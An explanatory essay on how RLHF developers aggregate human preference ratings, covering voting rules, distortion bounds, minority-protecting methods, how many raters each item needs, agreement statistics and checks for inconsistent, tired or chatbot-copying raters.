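A majority vote picks X. The mean favours Y, because the majority loses almost nothing by switching to Y and everyone else gains a great deal. Y seems the better choice here, although using the mean relies on one person's 0.9 being worth the same as another's.

A developer who collects only comparisons can't see these values. If the 60% valued Y at 0 instead of 0.9, X would have the higher mean, at 0.6 against 0.4, but the raters would still split 60–40. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when raters always choose what they prefer but differ in ways the data doesn't record, no method can reliably rank answers by their average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

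Real raters are less consistent, which helps a little because people who barely care will sometimes choose Y. If the minority always choose Y and the majority choose X less than five times in six, Y wins the vote. The vote therefore reflects strength of feeling, but only to the extent that it affects how consistently raters choose.

### How a reward model counts votes

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, when raters differ in unrecorded ways, a standard reward model ranks answers by their Borda count rather than by a majority vote on each pair. In a Borda election, voters rank the candidates, and each candidate gets a point for every rival a voter places below it. For a reward model, the equivalent is an answer's average share of the vote against all the other answers.

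The reason lies in how developers fit the scores. At the best fit, the following holds for every answer A:

sum over other answers B of σ(r(A) − r(B)) = sum over other answers B of P(A preferred to B)

The left side is the number of wins that the scores predict for A, and the right side is the number it actually gets. Since a higher score means more predicted wins, answers with more actual wins must have higher scores. The proof assumes that raters compare every pair equally often and that the model can give each answer any score. A real reward model computes scores from the text, so it will match the Borda count only approximately.

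The Borda count agrees with the majority when there are two answers, but it may not when there are three. Suppose the developer adds Y′, a slightly worse copy of joke Y. The majority now rank the jokes X, Y, Y′, and the minority rank them Y, Y′, X.

| Joke | Share against X | Share against Y | Share against Y′ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Y | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
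| Y′ | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Y now gets the highest score, although nobody has changed their mind and 60% still prefer X to Y. Adding a worse copy of X instead would have helped X. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) treats this sensitivity to copies as a serious flaw for chatbots, because a model often writes several nearly identical answers to one prompt.

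The Borda count can also neglect people who care a great deal. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American school students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students, so the reward model learns to favour answers that leave the grant out. This slightly improves the answers for most users and badly harms the few who need the money. The problem arises when some answers divide people more than others do. If raters' differences from the average follow the same pattern for every answer, the reward model generally ranks answers as the mean would.

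Ge and colleagues found, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, that if a reward model's score is a weighted sum of an answer's features, the fitted model can place one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second. The same weights apply to every pair, so the best overall fit may get one pair wrong to match the others better. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), weighting the comparisons suitably can prevent this. The same paper cites a proof that the standard method respects majorities if a single rater labels each comparison, but the "majority" on each pair then seems to be one person.

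### How much value comparisons can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how far a method can fall short by its distortion, which is the average value of the best possible choice divided by the average value of the method's choice, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 would be perfect, and 2 means that users could get half the value that the best choice would have given them.

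Their raters follow the Bradley-Terry-Luce formula, each with personal values between 0 and 1. A number β sets how decisive they are, so that a rater prefers A to B with probability σ(β × (value of A − value of B)). If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

however many people take part. Without the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of this figure.

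| β | How often raters choose an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | almost always | 5.0 | 25 |

Consistent raters make the guarantee worse, because a rater who never wavers reveals nothing about strength of feeling.

The proof uses an example with a neglected minority. Suppose 20% of people value one answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while the other 80% value that answer at 0 and all the others at 0.1. With β at 5, the minority nearly always choose their favourite, and the majority choose it 38% of the time because they only slightly prefer the alternatives. It therefore gets almost exactly half the votes when compared with any other answer. The other answers also tie with one another, so the developer sees only ties, although the minority's favourite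 has an average value of 0.20 and the rest have 0.08.

A different training method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat more than half the time, rather than scoring each answer. The guarantee still holds when training penalises moving away from the starting model, whereas RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with β.

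These are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues analyse one prompt at a time, so they don't show how much value current chatbots lose. With two jokes and decisive raters, Nash learning also picks the majority's favourite over joke Y, for an average of 0.6 instead of 0.94.

The same results apply to Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by fitting the same formula to visitors' votes. The top-ranked model could be much less useful to the average visitor than a lower-ranked one. The site also shows new and highly ranked models more often, and such uneven pairings can make the distortion unbounded.

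Researchers are looking for ways to recover how strongly raters prefer one answer over another. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies repeated comparisons by the same user on the same kind of task, since how often a user's choice changes shows how strong their preference is. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses raters' response times, because people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. A developer would have to separate these quick decisions from careless clicks.

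*The Sign Estimator* (2025) offers a method that needs neither but assumes that people's preferences are spread symmetrically around the average. The preferences of the raters of X and Y aren't symmetric, because a large group slightly prefers one and a smaller group strongly prefers the other.

### Rules that protect minorities

A developer who worries about neglected groups can choose the answer that is best for whichever group likes it least. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, follows this idea. In the joke example, X scores 0 with its less satisfied group and Y scores 0.9 with its own, so the rule picks Y.

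This protection can greatly lower the average value of the chosen answer. Suppose 99% of people value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0.3, while the other 1% value A at 0.2 and B at 0.31. The rule picks B, which gives each person in the 1% an extra 0.11 but lowers the average from 0.99 to 0.30. The developer also has to decide what counts as a group, and the ratings of a very small group may be mostly noise.

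Another option is to keep the whole distribution of values. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each answer a range of scores instead of a single one. They used Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, but left out which criterion each rater had used. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a chatbot to give harmful answers.

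An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher on 25% of the jailbreaks. For one of the new models, this fell to 13% when the researchers judged each answer by the bottom of its range of scores. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. But when they judged answers by the middle of the range, the jailbreak figure was 32%. Keeping the distribution therefore improved safety only when the researchers used its low end. However, judging answers by their worst scores can give a small group something close to a veto.

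### Juries and bridging

Conitzer and colleagues propose making the vote explicit. For each prompt, a jury of raters ranks several answers, and the developer combines the rankings by a stated rule before training the reward model. The choice of rule still matters, as their example of 23 voters shows.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
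| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

With the same rankings, each of the three answers wins under a different rule. Under the Borda count, C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff first removes C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs uses the majorities between pairs of answers, which here form a cycle, since A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. It drops the narrowest result, A's win over B, so B comes first.

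Using a jury for every prompt costs several times as much as using a single rater. Conitzer and colleagues also suggest training a model to predict how different people would rate an answer, then polling a simulated jury that matches the population. This resembles jury learning, in which the developer chooses the jury's make-up. A simulated jury is cheaper, but it relies on predictions about people who never saw the answer. Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographic details hardly improve such predictions for new raters, so a simulated pensioner's ratings may not closely match a real pensioner's.

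Bridging rules look for answers that please people who usually disagree. The best-known example is Community Notes on the social network X, formerly Twitter. Volunteers write notes that add context to posts, and others rate whether each note is helpful. The basic model predicts the rating that user u gives to note n as

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the overall average and i_u is how generously the user rates. The terms f_u and f_n place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which the model learns from the ratings, so their product is positive when the two are on the same side. The remaining term, i_n, is the support the note gets beyond what viewpoints explain, and it must be high for the note to appear under a post. The fitting program penalises large i_n more than large f_n, so it attributes support to viewpoint where it can.

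Suppose 80% of users have a viewpoint of +1 and 20% have −1, with μ at 0.5 and everyone equally generous. Everyone in the larger group and no one in the smaller group finds the first note helpful, while three-quarters of each group find the second note helpful. The first note has more support, at 80% against 75%, but viewpoint explains all of it, so f_n is 0.5 and i_n is 0. The second note has an f_n of 0 and ranks higher because its i_n is 0.25. Huang and colleagues used a simpler bridging rule for the public constitution.

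A bridging rule can reject a correct answer because one side refuses to accept it, so it is a poor way to settle factual questions such as the right dose of paracetamol. It can also favour bland answers that nobody dislikes. A single scale of viewpoints captures only the main division among users, so if that division is political, the rule may not detect that a joke offends pensioners of every party.

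### Asking for more than a choice

A developer can avoid some of these problems by asking raters for more than a choice between two answers. If raters had said which jokes they found acceptable, all of them would probably have accepted Y, and 40% would have rejected X.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried this with 20 people in Malaysia. Three of them judged each of 107 prompts and could mark any number of its three answers as acceptable. Some questions have more than one good answer. For example, a question about Malaysia's independence may reasonably be answered with 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when the wider federation of Malaysia was formed.

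On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers each had the support of a majority of the three raters. A rule that kept only the most popular answer would have discarded the others. One set of answers came first on 14 prompts but had majority support on 73.

The 79% doesn't show that raters agreed on which answers were good. Raters accepted 65% of all the answers, and if each rating had been an independent draw with that probability, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. But a forced choice would have hidden that raters accepted more than one answer in 70% of their judgments and gave coherent reasons for accepting answers that the single-winner rule would discard.

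Raters can also say how much better one answer is than another. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2025), Liu, Pan and colleagues report that reward models learned better when raters could use grades such as "slightly better", and that including some ties also helped. A developer might count a tie as half a vote for each answer. The paper's method requires the grades to be right on average, so if 70% of people would choose answer A, the graded votes for A should average 0.7.

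Finer scales also make better aggregation worthwhile. For *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (2025), Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues asked 39 crowdworkers in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable they felt discussing politics with relatives. Everyone answered on an 11-point scale. The researchers then used the answers of up to 20 people to predict the spread of answers among the other 19. They compared a method close to a simple average with a neural network that had learned how the first group's answers related to the second's.

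When answers were reduced to two options, the network needed about 17 people to match the simple method's result with 18. With five options it needed about ten, 44% fewer than the simple method, and with all eleven it needed 54% fewer. The network could learn, for example, that one rater was always harsh, so a mild score from that person meant others would probably be enthusiastic. Yes-or-no answers contain much less of this information.

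The saving shrank to 29% on a five-point scale when Kagrecha and colleagues measured performance in ways closer to reward-model training. After counting the extra ratings needed to train the network, they calculate that a project with 10,000 questions and 20 ratings for each would need 160,000 ratings instead of 200,000, a saving of 20%. The method relies on the same people answering many questions, and the study didn't involve comparing chatbots' answers. Still, several large projects already ask raters how strongly they prefer an answer, then reduce the reply to a simple choice before training. These projects could test richer aggregation without asking raters anything new.

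Finer scales give raters more room to exaggerate. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of three raters who honestly score an answer 3, 6 and 6, for a mean of 5. If the first rater reports 0 instead, the mean falls to 4, closer to what that rater wanted. The median stays at 6, so the first rater gains nothing by lying. But for the two jokes, the median is 1 for X and 0.9 for Y, so using it restores the majority's choice and loses the gain from averaging. The Borda count can also reward misreporting, such as ranking a strong rival last, and every reasonable voting rule can be manipulated in some situations. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) examines random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and follows that person's preference. Nobody gains by lying under this rule, but it would choose X 60% of the time, for an expected average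 value of about 0.74. Paid raters who don't know the rule and have no stake in the result have little reason to misreport, so the mean may be safe enough for them. The risk is greater in public consultations and on open voting sites, where people may take part because they want to change the outcome.

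## Setting raters per item and checking the labels

A developer who can afford 20,000 ratings could collect one for each of 20,000 items, a hundred for each of 200, or anything in between. Researchers usually call the number of items N and the number of raters per item K, so the budget is N × K ratings. This N is different from the effective number of raters, which is also written N.

### One budget, two purposes

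Suppose raters see two versions of each answer, one with a caveat and one without. Overall, 60% of people prefer the caveat, but this share varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If the developer records 1 for each choice of the caveat and 0 for the alternative, a single rating has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Differences between prompts contribute τ² = 0.2² = 0.04 of this, and differences between people who judge the same prompt contribute the other σ² = 0.20. If the raters are independent, the squared standard error of the overall share is

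τ²/N + σ²/(N × K)

The budget fixes N × K, so the second term is the same for every design. Putting more raters on each item leaves money for fewer items, which makes the first term larger.

| Items | Raters per item | Standard error, all prompts together | Typical standard error, one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1 | 0.35 points | 45 points |
| 4,000 | 5 | 0.45 points | 20 points |
| 800 | 25 | 0.77 points | 9 points |
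| 200 | 100 | 1.4 points | 4.5 points |

For training a reward model, the third column usually matters more, because the model uses the same weights for every prompt and benefits from seeing more prompts. One rater on each of 20,000 prompts is the natural choice. The developer might still hold back 2,000 ratings to check the labels, using 1,000 to measure disagreement between raters by putting five on each of 200 prompts, and 1,000 to measure inconsistency by asking some raters the same question twice.

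The last column matters more for testing whether the finished model can identify which prompts need a caveat. A single rater per prompt can only give a share of 0% or 100%. With 25 raters on each of 800 prompts, the developer knows each share to within about 9 points and can compare it with the model's prediction.

New items also cost money, because somebody has to write the prompts and generate the answers. For the overall share, the best number of raters per item is then

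K = √[(σ²/τ²) × (cost of a new item / cost of a rating)]

If a new item costs five times as much as a rating, K is √(5 × 5) = 5. A developer can estimate τ² and σ² from a pilot in which several people judge each prompt.

### How many raters a test needs

Raters' individual quirks cancel out across items if the developer averages all the ratings. But in many tests of models, the developer first turns each item's ratings into something else, such as a majority label or the size of a model's error, so the quirks don't cancel.

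Suppose two models predict how offensive people will find some jokes. Ratings of each joke have a standard deviation of one point. Model A always predicts the average rating correctly, and model B is always 0.4 points too high. Compared with one rater's score, A misses by 0.80 points on average and B by 0.86, so they look almost equally bad. Compared with the average of 25 raters, A misses by 0.16 and B by 0.40.

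With 1,000 ratings, the gap between the models' average errors is 5.3 standard errors if 1,000 jokes have one rater each, and 6.9 if 40 jokes have 25 raters each. But more jokes are better if the developer only counts how often A comes closer than B. A would come closer on about 579 of 1,000 jokes, 5.0 standard errors above an even split, or on about 34 of 40, 4.3 standard errors above. This example assumes B is equally wrong about every joke. If B's errors varied, relying on 40 jokes would be riskier.

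Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) studied this trade-off with simulations in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* They fitted statistical models to seven real datasets, including toxic comments and offensive tweets, and used these models to simulate ratings from people and from two AI systems. One system answered just as the people did, and the other's answers were slightly distorted. The researchers checked whether a standard significance test could detect that the first system was better.

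On a fixed budget of 2,500 ratings, the test became more sensitive as raters per item increased. For average error, as many as 100 raters per item could be worthwhile, and even with 1,000 items the test needed at least 25 raters per item. Homan and colleagues concluded that a simple count of wins gains more from extra items than from extra raters. They also cite a 2014 paper by Lin, Mausam and Weld, which advised using more items with one label each for training data, rather than more raters per item.

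These figures may be too high for developers whose model gives one fixed score per item. The simulated models, like the raters, gave K answers to each item, so raising K averaged out the models' randomness as well as the raters'. In another respect the figures may be too low, because the simulation treated every rating as coming from a new person.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, dealt with the second problem by resampling real ratings from datasets that identify each rater. They replaced 30% of one model's answers with random ones and looked for the smallest budget at which a test could detect the change, both with and without keeping each rater's ratings together. The figures in brackets are the numbers of raters per item that gave the clearest result.

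| Data and measure | Raters not tracked | Raters tracked |
|---|---|---|
| DICES, average error | 1,000 ratings (40) | 1,000 ratings (100) |
| DICES, accuracy of the most popular label | 5,000 ratings (40) | 5,000 ratings (40) |
| Toxic comments, average error | 500 ratings (9) | 1,000 ratings (20) |
| Toxic comments, accuracy of the most popular label | 500 ratings (1) | 2,500 ratings (1) |

Tracking raters weakened the evidence because each rater's habits affect every item they judge. The difference was larger when only 20% of the answers were random. On DICES, the accuracy test then needed 25,000 ratings without tracking, but with tracking, it failed even at 50,000.

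The toxic comment dataset provides little information about larger panels, which may be why its results seem to suggest that one rater per item is sometimes enough. It has only five raters per comment, so a simulated panel of 20 reuses the same five people's answers. When Pandita and colleagues cut DICES down to five raters, its results looked much like those for the comments. The advice about counting wins isn't settled either, since on two of the three datasets the clearest results for wins came with 100 raters per item.

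### Capturing how people divide

A developer may want a model to learn how opinion divides on each item. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, used sentence pairs like those in the study of nine AI judges, with labels from 100 people for each pair. Kohli trained a model on the labels of 3 to 100 of these people per pair, then measured how much of the full improvement over training on majority labels the model gained with each number of people.

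| Raters per item | Matching the shares who chose each label | Identifying which items divide people |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

A few raters are enough to estimate the share of the most popular label, which matters most for the first measure. The second measure depends more on minority views, which small panels often miss. If 10% of people hold a view, a panel of ten has about a one in three chance of missing it, and a panel of twenty about one in eight.

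A cheaper method is label smoothing, which trains the model to be slightly less certain about every item. Kohli tried five strengths of label smoothing, and none helped the model identify divisive items. Training on the full spread of labels did help, but it hardly changed how often the model's top answer was right. A developer who only wants the most popular answer therefore has little reason to pay for 50 raters per item.

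This experiment is about training, but it doesn't contradict the case for one rater per prompt. Kohli used the same 2,179 training items throughout, so the experiment didn't compare ten raters per item with one rater per item on ten times as many items.

Opinion can also split into opposing camps. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) uses a measure of polarisation that compares a second peak in the ratings with the main one. Suppose the shares of people rating a joke's offensiveness from 1 to 5 are 40%, 10%, 5%, 10% and 35%. The largest rise from one rating to the next, moving towards the second peak, is 25 percentage points (from 10% to 35%). Dividing that by the main peak's 40% gives about 0.63. The measure would be 0 if the ratings had only one peak.

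In repeated samples of different sizes, the estimates became steadier as raters were added, with little further gain after 20. This finding rests mainly on the two DICES datasets, because the others had about five raters per comment. Twenty raters can also be too few to show whether a particular minority explains the split. The measure needs at least three people from a group, and a group that makes up a tenth of the pool would supply only two of 20 raters on average.

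Combining comments doesn't solve this. If women find one joke offensive and men find another offensive, pooling the ratings makes both groups look divided, even though the members of each group agree on each joke. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos therefore measure polarisation on each item before averaging.

### What agreement statistics measure

Raters who click at random will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this when two raters label the same items:

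κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items they agree on, and p_e is the share they would agree on if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions.

Suppose Ann and Ben label 100 jokes and agree on 90. If each calls half the jokes offensive, chance agreement is 50% and κ is 0.40/0.50, or 0.80. If each calls only 10 offensive, chance agreement is 82% (0.1² + 0.9²) and κ falls to 0.08/0.18, or 0.44.

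Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of raters, even if some of them skip items:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

For Ann and Ben it gives almost the same results, 0.80 and 0.45. *KαLOS finds Consensus* (Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst, 2026), which adapts alpha to image labelling, repeats the usual reading of the scores, in which at least 0.8 is near-perfect, 0.6 is substantial and 0.4 is moderate. A score below zero suggests a systematic problem with the guidelines or the labelling. On that scale, Ann and Ben's agreement is near-perfect in one case and moderate in the other, although they disagree on ten jokes each time. A developer should therefore report the raw agreement and the mix of labels with the score.

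No fixed alpha threshold is suitable for judging a poll. If every joke in a set would offend 30% of adults, even a perfectly conducted random poll would have an alpha of about zero, because the variation in ratings would come from differences between people rather than between jokes.

A high score doesn't show that the labels are right either, because, as Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst point out, these statistics measure only consistency between raters. High agreement can come from a clear question or from herding. To find out which, the developer can give some of the items to new raters who work alone and have had no contact with the first group. If the question was clear, the new raters should agree with the original raters about as often as the original raters agreed with one another.

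### Looking for dependence

Most other checks use data that a developer already has, provided it recorded who gave each rating, when, and through which supplier. The developer should run these checks on a pilot of perhaps a few hundred items, while it can still change the instructions, and again on the finished data.

The quickest check is to count each rater's share of the labels. If a few people supplied a large part of the data, the developer can retrain the reward model without their labels and see how often the answer it scores highest changes on a separate set of prompts.

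The team can then leave out one supplier, region or age group at a time. Removing any fifth of the data will change some results, so the team should compare each change with the effect of removing randomly chosen raters who supplied the same number of labels. Suppose leaving out one supplier changes the preferred answer on 9% of prompts, while leaving out similar random sets changes it on 3% to 5%. That supplier's raters evidently judge differently, but they may not be wrong, since they could be the only people in the pool who know about 650 mg tablets.

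Items with known answers can reveal whether raters make the same mistakes. If two raters each err on 20% of such items independently, they will both be wrong on 4%. If they are both wrong on 12%, their error correlation is

ρ = (0.12 − 0.04) / (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5

On 200 items, the pair would share 24 errors instead of the 8 expected if their errors were independent. If this were typical of the pool, its effective number of raters could never exceed two.

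Difficult items cause some of this correlation even among raters who have never met. The developer can allow for that by comparing pairs of raters who share a supplier or a shift with pairs who don't. If errors correlate at 0.5 within suppliers and 0.1 between them, the developer should look for a cause within the suppliers. The test items should include common misconceptions, because easy items produce too few mistakes to compare.

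When raters answer again after a discussion or a suggestion, a control group that answers twice without either shows how many answers would have changed anyway. If 10% of answers change in the control group and 25% change after a discussion, the discussion probably caused most of the changes. If raters mostly switched to the answer of one confident colleague or a chatbot, that is a reason to keep their first answers.

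### Raters who contradict themselves

Asking the same rater the same question twice helps separate differences of taste from unstable answers. If two people disagree about a joke but each gives the same answer a week later, they probably have different senses of humour. If their answers keep changing, the developer may be treating guesses as preferences.

Suppose a rater compares the same two answers twice and has probability q of picking a particular one each time. The two choices will match with probability q² + (1 − q)². That is 82% if q is 0.9 and 58% if q is 0.7, so even fairly steady raters will often contradict themselves. Twenty repeated items per person are too few to tell a steady rater from an average one, since the standard error is about 9 points at 82%, but they can show how consistent the whole pool is. The developer should leave time between the two comparisons and swap the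 answers' positions, so that raters can't rely on memory or on always clicking the same side.

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that, on some issues, people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same question months apart. He concluded that many had no opinion to report, and survey researchers now call such answers non-attitudes.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for similar instability in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are. They took pairs of very similar items scored by the same person and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They found inconsistent scores in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

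Some of the PluriHarms pairs differed in meaning, so a gap between their scores could be reasonable. For pairs that the researchers judged equivalent, 17% of the scores still differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. The requests used technical language, so someone who knew little about reactors might not have realised that they meant the same thing.

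PRISM also had 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt, answer and model were identical. One participant scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 57% of these inconsistent cases as non-attitudes. They attributed another 32% to opinions formed on the spot, such as when one person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54. Participants often scored several models' answers side by side, so an ordinary greeting might have lost points because a better one appeared next to it.

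The inconsistency in PluriHarms didn't cancel out. More consistent raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, and removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Age, politics and other recorded traits hardly predicted who would be inconsistent, so a developer couldn't have screened these people out in advance.

But the new verdicts aren't necessarily better. A rater who gives almost everything 95 will look very consistent because their scores barely vary, so removing inconsistent raters may partly mean keeping severe ones. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering improves a reward model. A safer first step is to ask why answers change. If people have no view, the developer can offer "can't judge" or a tie. If wording changes their answers, the developer can use several wordings and average the results. Repeating items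 won't catch a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative", because that rater will be consistent while answering a different question from everyone else.

### Tired or distressed raters

A rater's judgment may also change with working conditions. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit for this. They worry that raters who spend hours reading about abuse or suicide may begin to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort over answers that move on to practical help.

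If a fifth of the ratings come from people under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, an even split becomes 53 to 47 in favour of that answer. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions won't remove this three-point shift. If the raters work for one supplier on the same schedule, many of their answers may shift together.

The paper offers this as a hypothesis and has no results. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge having little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot answers. Their main protocol tests models' answers to 200 prompts, a quarter of them neutral, to see whether models give extra comfort mainly when users are distressed. Even a positive result wouldn't show that the raters caused this, because a company may have deliberately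 trained its model to be comforting.

A developer with its own rating records can test the idea more directly. It can use timestamps to check whether choices drift during a session, whether they change after a run of disturbing prompts, and whether many raters change at the same time. It must also rule out a new guideline, a new model or a different mix of topics as the cause of any changes. Better still, it can randomly assign when raters see disturbing material and when they take breaks. If the same neutral items then get different ratings after a distressing hour, the working conditions are the likely reason. Whatever the results, shorter sessions and better support would be worth providing for the raters' sake.

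### Labels copied from a chatbot

An honest rater may often agree with a chatbot, so checking how often their choices match isn't enough to detect copying. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, instead measure whether a rater agrees with other raters in ways that the chatbot's answers don't explain.

1. The developer asks a chatbot to judge the same items.
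2. It separates the items on which the chatbot chose A from those on which it chose B.
3. Within each set, it calculates how often the rater agrees with another person about the same item.
4. It subtracts how often the rater's answer to one item matches the other person's answer to a *different* item in that set.

Suppose people choose A on 70% of the items for which the chatbot chose A. Two honest raters might agree on 75% of these items, because both notice some of the chatbot's odd choices. Their answers to different items would match 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), so each honest rater scores 0.17 (0.75 − 0.58). A rater who copies the chatbot always says A on these items. This matches an honest rater's answer 70% of the time, whether the item is the same or different, so the copier scores zero. Someone who clicks at random also scores about zero.

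Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing some real raters' labels with those of simulated cheats, who copied GPT-4, clicked at random or nearly always gave the most common label. On a dataset of comparisons between chatbot answers, the new method scored a randomly chosen real rater above a randomly chosen cheat 85% of the time on average. The figure was 70% for the best of four other methods and 68% for the Dawid–Skene method. For hateful, offensive and toxic comments, the new method was only one or two percentage points ahead of the best alternative.

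The test was easier than a real investigation in some respects. The developer's chatbot was the same model the cheats had copied, and the method is less reliable when the two models differ. The method also isn't designed to catch people who form their own opinion and then mix it with the chatbot's. Some of the original raters may also have been real cheats, whom the researchers had to count as honest.

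An honest rater whose taste matches the chatbot's would also score zero, so a developer shouldn't withhold pay because of a low score alone. The developer can use the scores to decide which raters to ask for a few explanations or a supervised session, and can compare suppliers by their average scores. The method only works when several people judge the same items, which is another reason not to spend the whole budget on items with one rater each.

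### From symptom to remedy

The same symptom can have an innocent cause, so a developer should run a confirming test before it removes anyone's labels.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Confirming test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few people supplied most of the labels | No limit on individual work | Retrain without them and compare the results | Cap each person's share, or give their labels less weight |
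| Results change when one supplier is left out | Different instructions, habits or local knowledge | Give the same items to several suppliers and ask for reasons | Correct the instructions, or recruit more people with that knowledge |
| Raters disagree with one another but not with themselves | Different tastes, or different readings of the question | Ask raters to explain the question in their own words | Keep the spread of answers, or reword the question |
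| Raters contradict themselves | No settled view, sensitivity to wording, or carelessness | Vary the wording, offer "can't judge" and add attention checks | Allow ties, average over wordings, or retrain careless raters |
| Raters agree strongly and share mistakes on known items | Copying, a common source, or a common misconception | Collect private answers from new raters elsewhere | Hide earlier answers, separate groups and recruit people with other knowledge |
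| Later answers move towards one person or a chatbot | Influence, or a good argument | Check known answers and a group that answered twice alone | Use the first answers unless accuracy improved |
| Choices drift during a session | Tiredness, distress, or a changing mix of items | Randomise the order of items and the timing of breaks | Shorten sessions, add support and collect the affected ratings again |
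| Labels follow a chatbot's choices closely | Copying, or a shared taste | Score agreement with other people beyond what the chatbot explains | Speak to the raters, pay for enough time and replace copied labels |
| Ratings form two separate peaks | Groups with opposing views | Collect at least 20 ratings per item, with several from each group | Report the groups separately and don't rely on the average |
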